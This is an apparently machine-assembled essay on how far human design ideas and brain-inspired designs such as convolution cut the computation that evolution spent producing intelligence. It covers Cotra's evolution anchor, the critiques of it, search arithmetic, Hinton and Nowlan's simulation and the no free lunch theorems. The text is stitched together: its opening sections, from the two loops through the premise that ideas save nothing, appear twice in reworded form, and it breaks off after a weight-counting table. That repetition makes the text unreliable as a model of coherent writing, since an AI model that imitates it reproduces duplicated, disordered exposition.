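# Human design insight and ideas from the brain as savings in the search for artificial intelligence

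## What is the search that human ideas are said to shorten?

Human-level intelligence has arisen once, as far as anyone knows, after natural selection had acted on animals with nervous systems for more than half a billion years. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) hope to reach it within decades. They know some mathematics, which kinds of machine learn well, and a little about how brains work. This knowledge lets them skip designs that a blind search would have to try. Forecasters disagree about how much it lets them skip, which matters because some estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI start with the size of evolution's search and then reduce it to account for human ideas.

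### Two loops

A search tests candidates and builds the next ones from those that did well. Natural selection fits this description, although nobody runs it. Genomes differ from one animal to the next, and each one guides the growth of a body and a brain. The candidates are these different ways of building a nervous system. An animal's life tests the one it was born with, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common. Any process like this that chooses a learner's design is called the outer search.

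Within each of those lives, a single brain also learns, using the design it has. A bee learns where the flowers are, and a child learns a language. This is called inner learning. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but its genes can pass to its offspring.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on when "transformative AI" might arrive, puts the human genome at about 750 megabytes and the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, at 10^14 to 10^15. Even at the low end, that is only one bit of genome for every 17,000 or so synapses, so the genome has to be something more like a recipe for growing a learner than a wiring diagram. Cotra guesses that evolution tuned the parts of that recipe that affect learning over hundreds of millions of generations. These parts include the brain's layout, its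 motivation and attention, its development in childhood, and the rules by which synapses change.

The two loops offset each other's weaknesses. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the outer loop as slow and wasteful of examples but tied to real outcomes, and the inner loop as fast and needing fewer examples but liable to go wrong. An animal can learn the wrong lesson from experience, but evolution selects on whether it actually leaves offspring.

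AI development has the same structure. Researchers choose an architecture (the layout of units and connections in a neural network), a rule for adjusting the connections, a goal, and a supply of data. Training then sets the weights, the numbers that determine how strong each connection is. The usual rule is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which runs some examples through the network, measures the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Researchers compare the trained network with its rivals, keep what worked, and try again. The researchers, or an automated search they set up, play the role of natural selection, and a training run corresponds to a lifetime.

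The match is loose in one important way, because an untrained network is far less prepared than a newborn. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play by Cotra's count, while a human professional needs a few years. She doubts that anyone will soon write by hand a learning rule that learns as efficiently as a person. She guesses that powerful AI will come through meta-learning, in which SGD finds a network that has its own, better way of learning new skills. In that case training does part of what natural selection did for humans, and a training run is more like a stretch of ancestry than a childhood. Either way, something has to prepare the machine as selection prepared the newborn, and human ideas might do a large or small part of that.

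### How large was evolution's search?

Cotra's report gives a rough answer by estimating how many floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers, all the nervous systems in our ancestry performed in total. The estimate has three factors.

The first is time. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the earliest nervous systems to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.

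She then estimates the number of animals alive at any moment from the population of nematodes, a phylum of tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today, and she assumes that 10^21 was typical of the whole period.

The last factor is what each animal computes. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, and she credits each worm with 10^4 FLOP per second. Hence:

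10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

The estimate can leave out everything with a larger brain because the average ancestor was tiny. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP per second each come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and people have been that numerous for only a very small fraction of the period.

The result, 10^41 FLOP, is the evolution anchor. (Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on the report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives it as 10^45, but the report itself has 10^41.) Cotra estimates that one human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP from birth to age 32, so the search that made human learning possible used about 10^17 times as much computation as one person's learning over those years. The central estimates from all of Cotra's other methods fall between these two figures.

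The exponent is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Cotra released the report as a draft with its numbers "very much in flux". *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the objections and considers how each would change the figure. One, raised by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, is that animals need a world to live in, so anyone who reran evolution would have to compute the world as well as the brains. By Ahuja and Schmidt's numbers for his version, a modest simulated world adds no visible amount to the 10^41 estimate, whereas a simulation of the Earth molecule by molecule would take 10^60. The result depends on how detailed a world must be for intelligence to evolve in it, a question they spent about fifteen hours on without making much headway.

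Ahuja and Schmidt also made an estimate based on energy. Ege Erdil, another critic of the anchor, had converted the sunlight that reaches the Earth into computation at the best rate that physics permits, which gives 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that rate with the one a human brain or body achieves and got 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, respectively. The agreement with Cotra is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods convert biology into FLOP using guesses about how much computation a neuron's activity represents.

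Erdil's other, more serious objection is that observers exist only where the search succeeded. If life on most planets with worms never gets any further, then we were lucky, and we should expect a rerun to take more search than our history did. Ahuja and Schmidt record this as an upward correction of up to six orders of magnitude.

### The premise that ideas save nothing

The 10^41 figure is about the past, so to turn it into a forecast Cotra has to assume that our architectures and optimisation algorithms are about as efficient as natural selection. By this she means that human design would have saved very little of the computation needed to simulate selection from a primitive start, such as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. The evolution anchor is therefore roughly the computation AI would take if human ideas saved none of it.

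She doubts this hypothesis and gives it a weight of 10%. She sees about a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough with 2020 methods. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of her report for lay readers, calls the evolution estimate "very conservative", arguing that machine learning makes much faster progress than natural selection's kind of trial and error.

There are several reasons to expect engineers to do better than evolution. Population sizes in nature depend on how many animals a habitat can feed. Nothing adjusted them to limit the computation used per improvement, and Cotra thinks they were probably far too large by that standard.

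The signal that guides selection is also very noisy. An animal with a slightly better brain may drown anyway. In the textbook approximation, a new mutation that raises the expected number of offspring by a small fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of surviving, and in a population of *N* it then takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to reach everyone. With an advantage of 3% in a population of 100,000, about 94 of every 100 such mutations vanish by bad luck, and the rest need about 770 generations to spread. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an essay on these limits, concludes that selection is simpler than a brain and correspondingly slower and less efficient. An engineer can run the same test on the same network a thousand times and average the results. Gradient descent also uses every error it measures to correct every weight, whereas a death doesn't show which gene was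 at fault.

I think AlphaStar is weak evidence that engineers search more efficiently than natural selection. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, which is less than Cotra estimates evolution used in one second. She points out that if engineers were only as efficient as selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish.

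## What is the search that human ideas are said to shorten?

As far as anyone knows, human-level intelligence has arisen only once, after natural selection had acted on animals with nervous systems for more than half a billion years. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) hope to reach it within decades. They know some mathematics, which kinds of machines learn well, and a little about how brains work, and each piece of that knowledge lets them skip designs that a blind search would have to try. AI forecasters dispute how much researchers can skip, because some estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI start with the size of evolution's search and then reduce it to account for human ideas.

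### Two loops

A search, in this sense, tries candidates, tests them, and builds the next candidates from those that did well. Natural selection fits this description, although nobody runs it. Genomes vary between animals, and each genome guides the growth of a body and a brain. Each candidate is a way of building a nervous system, and the test is whether the animal survives and how many offspring it leaves. Variants that leave more offspring become more common. The process that chooses a learner's design, whatever it is, is called the outer search.

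A second process, inner learning, runs within each of those lives. It is the learning that one brain does with the design it has, as when a bee learns where the flowers are or a child learns a language. An animal can pass on its genome, but most of what it learned is lost when it dies.

The human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain it builds. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on when "transformative AI" might arrive, puts the genome at about 750 megabytes and the brain's connections, or synapses, at 10^14 to 10^15. Even at the low end, that is one bit of genome for about every 17,000 synapses, so the genome has to be something more like a recipe for growing a learner. Cotra guesses that evolution tuned the parts of that recipe that affect learning over hundreds of millions of generations: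 the brain's layout, its motivation and attention, its development in childhood, and the rules by which synapses change.

The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the outer loop as slow and needing many examples but grounded in the truth, and the inner loop as fast and needing few examples but prone to error. An animal can learn the wrong lesson from experience, but natural selection acts on whether it actually leaves offspring.

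AI development has the same structure. Researchers choose an architecture (the layout of units and connections in a neural network), a rule for adjusting the connections, a goal, and data. Training then sets the weights, the numbers that determine the strength of each connection. The usual rule is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which runs some examples through the network, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce it. Researchers compare the trained network with others, keep what worked, and try again. The researchers, or an automated search they set up, play the role of natural selection, and a training run plays the role of a lifetime.

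The match is loose in one important place, because a fresh network is far less prepared than a newborn. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play by Cotra's count, while a human professional needs a few years. She doubts that anyone will soon write by hand a learning rule that needs as little experience as a person does. She guesses that powerful AI will come through meta-learning, in which SGD finds a network with its own, better way of learning new skills. Training would then do part of what natural selection did for humans, and a training run would resemble a period of evolution more than a childhood. Either way, something has to prepare the machine as selection prepared the newborn, and human ideas might do a large or small part of that.

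### How large was evolution's search?

In her report, Cotra roughly estimates how much computation all the nervous systems in our ancestry performed in total. She measures it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. To get the estimate, she multiplies a length of time, a number of animals and a rate of computation per animal.

Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the earliest nervous systems to the point where animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16. For the number of animals she looks to nematodes, a phylum of tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive today, and she takes 10^21 as typical of the whole period. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, and she credits each worm with 10^4 FLOP per second. Hence:

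10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

Leaving out everything with a larger brain is reasonable because the average ancestor was tiny. Even seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP per second each come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and people have been that numerous for only a very small fraction of the period.

The result, 10^41 FLOP, is the evolution anchor. (Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives it as 10^45, but the report itself has 10^41.) Cotra estimates that one human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP between birth and the age of 32, so the search used about 10^17 times as much computation as the lifetime of learning it made possible. The central estimates from all of Cotra's other methods fall between these two figures.

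The exponent is very uncertain. Cotra released the report as a draft with its numbers "very much in flux". In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) collected objections to the figure and described how each would change it. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, for example, objected that animals need a world to live in, so anyone who reran evolution would have to compute the world as well as the brains. In Ahuja and Schmidt's estimates for his version of the objection, a simulated world adds a negligible amount to 10^41, but simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10^60. The amount added depends on how detailed a world intelligence needs in order to evolve, and they spent about fifteen hours on that question without much progress.

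Ahuja and Schmidt also made an estimate from energy. Ege Erdil, another critic of the anchor, had calculated that the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10^45 FLOP at the best rate physics permits. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that physical limit with the rate that a human brain or body achieves and got 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 respectively. The agreement with Cotra is a little less impressive than it looks, since both methods convert biology into FLOP using guesses about how much computation a neuron's activity represents.

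Erdil's other objection is that evolution on Earth may have been lucky, since observers exist only where the search succeeded. If most planets with worms never get any further, then the Earth's history was an unusually short run, and a rerun should take more computation than the original did. Ahuja and Schmidt list this as an upward correction of up to six orders of magnitude.

### The premise that ideas save nothing

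The 10^41 figure describes the past. To use it as a forecast, Cotra has to assume that our architectures and optimisation algorithms are about as efficient as natural selection. She explains that human design would then have done very little to reduce the computation below what it would take to simulate selection from a primitive start, such as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. The evolution anchor is therefore roughly the computation AI would require if human ideas saved none.

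She does not think this hypothesis describes our world. She gives it a weight of 10%, and puts the chance that this much computation or less would be enough with 2020 methods at about 90%. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of her report for lay readers, Karnofsky calls the evolution estimate "very conservative", arguing that machine learning progresses much faster than natural selection's kind of trial and error.

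There are several reasons to expect engineers to do better than evolution. Population sizes in nature depend on how many animals a habitat can feed. Nothing adjusted them to limit the computation used per improvement, and Cotra thinks they were probably far too large by that standard.

Selection also gets a very noisy signal, since an animal with a slightly better brain may still drown. In the textbook approximation, a new mutation that raises the expected number of offspring by a small fraction *s* has a chance of only about 2*s* of surviving, and if it does, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*. With an advantage of 3% in a population of 100,000, about 94 in every 100 such mutations vanish by chance, and the rest need some 770 generations to spread. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an essay on these limits, concludes that selection is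 simpler than a brain and correspondingly slower and less efficient. An engineer can average out the noise by testing the same network a thousand times. Gradient descent goes further, because it uses every error it measures to correct every weight, while a death doesn't show which gene was at fault.

AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP, which Cotra estimates is less than one second of evolution. She points out that if engineers were only as efficient as selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. Its skill at StarCraft is therefore evidence that engineers can produce particular skills more efficiently than selection. It is weaker evidence about the general ability to learn, for which the anchor is meant to estimate the compute. AlphaStar, which practiced one game for 400,000 years, lacked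 that ability.

Cotra nonetheless kept her estimate centred on 10^41. She had also left out some computation, such as that needed to evolve whatever came before neurons. She assumed that these omissions and the likely improvements cancel out, which she calls a fudge.

### Where the ideas come from

A human idea can give a learner a prior, or inductive bias, which is anything in the learner's design that favours some solutions over others before it has seen any data. Cotra suggests that babies may be born with several, including a sense of what faces look like, an expectation that objects have edges, and some intuitive physics. A prior can reduce the data a learner needs. For example, a learner that assumes the data lie on a straight line can find that line from two exact points, while one that allows any curve needs many more. But if the true relationship is curved, the first learner will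 never get it right.

A design insight is a human idea that rules out most candidate designs without testing them. A design with twenty yes-or-no choices has 1,048,576 possible combinations. Someone who knows the right answer to ten of the choices has 1,024 combinations left to try. Designers often build their insights into the machine as priors.

Cotra's figures suggest how much computation a very good prior might save. In one of her scenarios, a network of roughly brain size, with about 3 × 10^14 adjustable numbers, is trained on tasks that take about a year each, which needs 10^38 FLOP. In another, the network takes as much computation to run and the tasks are similarly long, but it has only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10^8. Training it needs about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, some 30,000 times less. She doubts that researchers could soon write such a compact description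 of a network, since they would have to understand how the genome builds a brain or find something equally good without that understanding.

Design insights come from general understanding and from findings about brains. General understanding covers mathematics, engineering, and the lessons of trial and error. Calculus, for example, supplies the gradient in gradient descent without any study of the brain. Some of this understanding itself came from earlier searches that included failed experiments. With findings about brains, natural selection has already done the search. By running experiments on how a circuit in the eye responds to light, a physiologist can give engineers a design that took many millions of years to evolve. Researchers still have to interpret the design correctly and work out which parts serve learning and which only keep cells alive and growing.

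Evolution, the outer search, produced the brains that mathematicians and engineers think with, so it contributed even to ideas that owe nothing to neuroscience. Any estimate of what human insight saves, including the wide range that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have given, therefore compares a search run by intelligent beings with a blind one. It does not show how much search it would take for intelligence to arise where there was none. It also does not show who will do the remaining work. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, has argued that people, not automated searches, will invent the learning algorithms.

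### What an idea can save

An idea can save training examples, training compute, or the number of designs that researchers must try. The number of examples that a learner needs to reach a given accuracy is its sample complexity. The three are connected by simple arithmetic:

total compute = designs tried × examples per training run × FLOP per example

Suppose a group tries 1,000 designs and trains each on 10^9 examples at 10^10 FLOP per example. Each run takes 10^19 FLOP and the whole project takes 10^22. Dividing any one of the three factors by ten divides the total by ten, but the three kinds of savings help with different problems. A method that needs a tenth of the examples but ten times the computation on each leaves the total unchanged. It can still make a large difference for a robot that wears out its joints with every attempt, or for a rare disease with few recorded cases, whereas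 reducing the computation per example would help in neither case. An insight that cuts the designs from 1,000 to ten does not reduce the 10^19 FLOP needed for the final training run.

The evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP is a single total for the outer search and the inner learning, because every animal that ever lived was both a design being tested and a learner being trained. One can ask how much human ideas might reduce that total, but the total alone doesn't show whether the reduction would come from better learners or from fewer failed designs.

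Forecasters have mostly measured savings in training compute. Cotra based her estimate of the gains from new ideas mainly on Hernandez and Brown (2020), who found that a 2019 image classifier could match a well-known 2012 one with 44 times less training computation. She lowered the estimate to about 30% a year because progress on a narrow benchmark might overstate the trend. Astral Codex Ten, using later figures from the research group Epoch AI, puts the actual gain at about 200% a year. It attributes most of the error in her forecast, whose central date for human-level AI now looks decades too late, to her 30% figure. Savings in the number of designs tried are harder to measure because researchers seldom publish the designs that failed.

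## Why can the same correct idea save a great deal of search or almost none?

Even if researchers don't publish their failed designs, we can calculate with simple arithmetic how many of those failures an idea could have prevented. That number depends on both the idea and what a searcher learns from a failed attempt.

### What one bit is worth

Suppose exactly one of *N* equally likely candidates is right, and a wrong guess rules out only that candidate. Computer scientists call this a needle in a haystack. The best strategy is to try the candidates in random order without repeats, which takes (*N* + 1)/2 guesses on average. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018), a survey of how hard such searches are, covers this result.

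A true answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question carries one bit of information and removes half the candidates. After *k* such answers, *N*/2^*k* candidates remain, so each bit saves log10(2) = 0.301 orders of magnitude. Burin and Shayevitz (2017), in *Reducing Guesswork via an Unreliable Oracle*, prove that the saving is nearly the same when some candidates are likelier than others. By a lemma in *Distributed Storage for Data Security* (2014), no hint of *k* bits can cut the guessing by more than a factor of 2^*k*.

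If evolution guessed blindly, each bit of design information would halve the search, and cutting Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^27 would take only about 47 bits (14/0.301), or six characters of plain text. But natural selection keeps partial improvements and builds on them, so it would have needed fairly little search to find much of what an engineer could offer.

### Twenty switches

A design with twenty yes-or-no choices has about a million possible settings. If only one setting is right and nothing works until all twenty choices are correct, knowing ten of them leaves 1,024 settings to search, so ten bits of knowledge cut the search about a thousandfold.

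Now suppose the score is the number of correct switches. The searcher measures any starting position, then flips each switch in turn, keeping the change if the score rises and undoing it if the score falls. This finds the correct position in twenty flips. (The proof in *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015) gives *n* + 1 measurements for *n* switches, counting the measurement of the starting position.) The designer who knows ten switches needs ten flips, so the same correct knowledge now saves only a factor of two.

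The saving depends on how many trials the search would have needed to find the ten bits without the idea. When every correct switch raises the score, each flip yields one full bit. In the haystack, a wrong guess eliminates one setting in a million and yields about 0.0000014 bits. On the smooth problem, a trial can yield even more than one bit, because a score between 0 and 20 can carry up to 4.4 bits. Doerr describes strategies that flip many switches at once and need only about *n*/log *n* trials for *n* switches. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) reports that most classic evolutionary algorithms need about *n* log *n* trials or more, but *n* log *n* is still tiny next to 2^*n*.

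Real problems probably fall somewhere between the two. Suppose the switches form two blocks of ten, and the score rises only when a whole block is right. A searcher who works on one block at a time has 2 × 1,024 settings to try. What ten known switches save then depends on where they are:

| When the score rises | Settings to try, knowing nothing | Settings to try, knowing ten switches | Saving |
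|---|---|---|---|
| Only when all twenty are right | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 1,024 times |
| When a block of ten is right; five known in each block | 2,048 | 64 | 32 times |
| When a block of ten is right; one whole block known | 2,048 | 1,024 | 2 times |
| With every correct switch | 20 | 10 | 2 times |

A designer can also help without knowing any of the switches. Finding a score that gives partial credit cuts the search from a million trials to twenty, a saving of about 50,000 times, which is far more than knowing half the answer saved. Gradient descent depends on this kind of partial credit, because a pass-or-fail score would not show which way to move the weights.

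### Learning as a source of partial credit

An outer search can also get partial credit from inner learning. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed this by simulating the hardest form of the twenty-switch problem.

Each simulated organism has twenty genes, and each gene controls one possible connection in a small neural network. Only one complete wiring gives any advantage in reproduction. A gene can fix its connection correctly, fix it wrongly, or leave it undecided, as a switch for the organism to set during its life. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, a later study of the same model, gives the settings. There are 1,000 organisms, and at the start a quarter of the genes are correct, a quarter wrong and half undecided. An organism gets up to 1,000 trials, and in each one it sets all its undecided switches at random. If it hits on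 the right wiring, it stops. An organism that succeeds on trial *i* has a fitness of

1 + 19 × (1000 − *i*)/1000

so fitness runs from 1 for an organism that never succeeds to 20 for one that has the right wiring from the start. Fitter organisms are likelier to become parents. A child combines genes from two parents and inherits nothing that either of them learned.

Hinton and Nowlan report that evolution without learning never solved the problem, which had a million possible settings. With learning, the wrong genes had disappeared by about generation 20, according to Houghton (2024), *Cooperation as well as learning*. Those 20 generations contained about 20,000 organisms.

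In Harvey's figures, an organism with no wrong genes and all twenty undecided has an expected fitness of 1.009, barely above that of an organism that cannot succeed. Expected fitness rises to 1.29 with 15 undecided, 7.9 with ten and 19.4 with five. Selection can therefore favor organisms with more correct genes, even before any has all twenty. Only about three of the first thousand organisms have no wrong gene (0.75^20 is 0.3%), but once one of them succeeds, it can have many times the usual number of offspring. Within about ten generations, half or more of the population's genes typically descend from that first winner.

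Learning can guide evolution toward a solution only from starting points where the learner can find that solution. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, points out that the numbers were chosen deliberately. With half of twenty genes undecided, there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations to try, and each organism gets 1,000 trials. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015) calculated in *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution* that with thirty genes and the same 1,000 trials, even a very large population of learners would need more than a thousand generations.

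Santos and colleagues also dispute the main result. They ran the simulation without learning 100 times, and in 14 runs the right wiring took over the population within 150 generations. With about ten times as many organisms, it would almost always have done so. Hinton and Nowlan thought mating would break up a correct set of genes faster than selection could spread it, but a short calculation by Santos and colleagues shows that this is wrong for Hinton and Nowlan's own model.

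The more important objection here is about how to count the search. A thousand organisms with a thousand trials each make up to a million guesses per generation, so the learning population used more guesses in its first two generations than it would take to try every setting once. Learning reduced the number of organisms needed but added trials. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a learning trial is much faster and takes much less energy than growing a new body, which is surely true of animals. But the evolution anchor counts learning too, so using more trials to reduce the number of organisms would not be a saving by that measure.

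Hinton and Nowlan's learner is about the worst one possible, since it guesses at random and remembers nothing. They note that a learner able to use structure in its task would strengthen their argument. The partial credit also doesn't have to come from learning. Houghton removed the learning and put organisms into groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each property, at least one member had the correct gene. The average number of correct genes rose quickly from six to sixteen out of twenty.

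How much this matters in nature depends on whether evolution could already reach good designs through small improvements. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that biologists who think so have little reason to care about the effect. Likewise, engineers' insights help most where partly correct solutions score no better than wrong ones, so trial and error has nothing to build on.

### Does a person have to supply the prior?

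A learner with no prior cannot learn. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorems, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s and looks back on in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020).

Suppose a learner has seen ten photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" and must label an eleventh. If every possible way of labelling photographs is equally likely, exactly half of the ways that agree with the first ten call the eleventh a cat, so the ten examples don't help. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states that in two-way classification any learner gets 50% right on average over all such problems. Likewise, averaged over every possible way of scoring the candidates in a search, a method that moves towards better scores does no better than one that moves towards worse ones.

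Wolpert assumes that all problems are equally likely in order to show that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on. Nobody believes the assumption, and he says explicitly that he does not recommend it. He also warns that knowing the real world is not uniform does not help in choosing an algorithm unless one also knows something about how it departs from uniformity. Even preferring the method that did best on held-out data rests on an assumption about that departure, though hardly anyone disputes it.

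*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proposes giving machines a general preference for simple explanations, which requires no knowledge of any particular field. This is an alternative to building in knowledge of each field, which people often use the no free lunch theorem to justify. Wolpert replies to arguments of this type that they simply assume a particular prior. He is right, but designers can supply one prior that works for most of what we care about much more easily than a new one for every task. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks already have biases that suit it.

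The theorem also doesn't specify where the prior comes from. The newborn's prior came from natural selection, not from a person. But *The Famine of Forte* (2016) proves that finding a problem on which an algorithm has an advantage of *b* bits takes at least *b* bits of information. Those bits must come from somewhere, such as a designer or an earlier search.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) argues that features such as hard-coded symmetries and external memory let current networks give exact answers outside their training data only because people put in structure that matches whatever generated the data. The paper presents this as a limit of existing architectures and calls for ones that find the structure themselves.

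### What a wrong idea costs

All of this assumes that the designer is right. In the haystack version, if even one of the ten "known" switches is set wrong, the right answer is not among the 1,024 settings, so trying all of them would fail.

Even mild doubt about an idea makes the search much longer. Suppose the designer is 90% sure of each of the ten switches. All ten will be right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A designer who first tries the 1,024 settings that fit all ten hunches, then searches blindly through the rest if they fail, needs about 342,000 guesses on average, against 524,000 with no idea. Using the hunches to order the whole search works much better. Trying the settings that fit all ten hunches, then those that break one, then two, and so on takes about 20,000 guesses. That is 26 times fewer than a blind search, but still far more than the 500 or so needed if the designer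 were certain. Burin and Shayevitz make the same distinction in their guessing game, where a reliable answer eliminates candidates and an unreliable one can only reorder them.

On the smooth version, a mistake does very little harm. Testing a doubtful switch takes the designer one flip, and refusing to test it still leaves nineteen switches out of twenty right, which may be good enough.

A similar choice arises in Hinton and Nowlan's simulations, where each gene can be fixed or left for learning to set. An organism with five undecided genes loses about 3% of its fitness, since it soon learns the right settings. But a single wrongly fixed gene makes success impossible, whatever the organism learns. Selection removed the wrong genes quickly, while undecided ones remained for hundreds of generations.

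A wrong prior can also make the right answer slow to find without ruling it out. Rocha and colleagues trained small networks, whose output consists of straight pieces with at most twelve bends, to reproduce the curve *y* = *x*². Increasing the data from five points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the bends were better placed. Beyond the range of the data, such a network continues in a straight line while the true curve bends away from it.

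Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, measured how a prior that fits one task affects learning on others. They started from the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and replaced some of its fixed mathematical functions with ones that an automatic procedure tuned to a single task. They then froze these functions and trained new networks from scratch. Designs tuned to four-digit addition or nested arithmetic learned those tasks two to three times faster than the standard transformer, but many of them did worse than it on other tasks after the same number of training steps. These tasks were tiny and artificial. On ordinary text and computer code, the gains were much smaller, but the tuned designs carried over much better from one dataset to another.

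## Did convolution come from the visual cortex, and what does it save?

Convolution is the usual example of a design that engineers took from the brain. A convolutional network processes an image through small windows and applies the same weights at every position. These networks dominated computer vision in the 2010s. The design is a good test case because each part has a known origin and researchers have run ablations on it, removing one part at a time and measuring how much worse the network did.

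### From cat neurons to handwritten digits

In the late 1950s the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Their 1959 paper described "simple cells", each of which responds to light in one small part of the scene, its receptive field. Light in one region of the field excites the cell, and light in the region beside it usually inhibits it, so each cell detects something like a bar or an edge in a particular place. In 1962 they described "complex cells", which respond to a bar at a given angle anywhere within a larger area, and suggested that each collects signals from many simple cells.

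Kunihiko Fukushima turned this arrangement into an artificial network, the neocognitron, in 1980. Some of its layers detected patterns in small patches of the image, and the layers between them made the result less sensitive to a pattern's exact position. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this type to read handwritten digits, using backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error. *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024) calls their network the first practical convolutional network. Convolutional networks became dominant in computer vision only when computers and datasets had grown much larger, about fifty years after the cat recordings.

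### Locality, sharing and pooling

In a fully connected, or dense, layer, every unit computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the image. A convolutional layer computes the same kind of sum under two restrictions.

Locality restricts each unit to a small window, such as three pixels by three. With weight sharing, all units that detect the same pattern use the same weights, wherever their windows are. This set of weights is called a filter, and the grid of results it produces is called a channel. A layer usually has many filters, perhaps 64, so it can detect many patterns at each position.

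Pooling then shrinks each channel by replacing every small block of neighbouring results with their maximum or average, so it no longer matters where in the block the pattern appeared. Pooling has no weights to learn. Later units also depend on a larger area of the image, because each layer works on the output of the one before. For example, a unit in a second layer of 3×3 windows depends on a 5×5 patch of the original.

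*Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) gives a small example. A two-by-two filter fits in two positions on an image two pixels high and three wide, so the layer has two outputs. A dense layer would need 12 weights, one from each of the six pixels to each output. Locality removes the two connections from each output to pixels outside its window, which leaves eight weights. Sharing makes both windows use the same four weights. A convolutional layer is therefore a dense layer in which the designer has fixed many weights at zero and forced the rest to repeat.

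Convolution's restrictions contain knowledge about images. A dense network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. If someone shuffled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, a dense network would learn just as well as from the originals, while a convolutional network would do much worse.

### Which part did the cortex supply?

Locality and pooling have clear counterparts in Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells, but weight sharing doesn't. It requires the receptive fields of one channel to be exact copies of one another, shifted across the image. Gershman uses the original recordings to show that real receptive fields are not so uniform. Some simple cells had a long, narrow central region with wide flanks, and others had a large centre with slit-shaped flanks. In many cells the two flanks differed in size and shape, and some cells had only two regions,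 side by side. The fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of visual angle, a wide range given that the sharpest part of vision covers about one degree.

Variety among cells doesn't by itself contradict weight sharing, since a layer with 64 filters can have 64 differently shaped fields at every position. Sharing requires the same mixture of cells everywhere. Hubel and Wiesel later reported, in 1974, that receptive fields grow larger with distance from the centre of gaze, which clearly breaks this rule. Fukushima did not cite that paper. Even if sharing weights were useful, a brain would have trouble doing it, because each neuron has its own synapses and a change in one is not copied to thousands of others.

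Engineers got the idea of local connections from the visual cortex and added weight sharing themselves. Gershman concludes that weight sharing was biologically implausible from the beginning but very important in practice, because it left so few weights to learn.

### Counting the weights

The first layer of a network might take a 224×224-pixel colour photograph, with three numbers per pixel, and produce 64 channels of the same height and width. The input would then have 150,528 numbers and the output 3,211,264.

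| Layer | Weights | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 150,528 × 3,211,264 ≈ 4.8 × 10^11 | 4.8 × 10^11 |
| With 3×3 windows | 27 × 3,211,264 ≈ 8.7 × 10^7 | 8.7 × 10^7 |
| With 3×3 windows and sharing | 27 × 64 = 1,728 | 8.7 × 10^7 |

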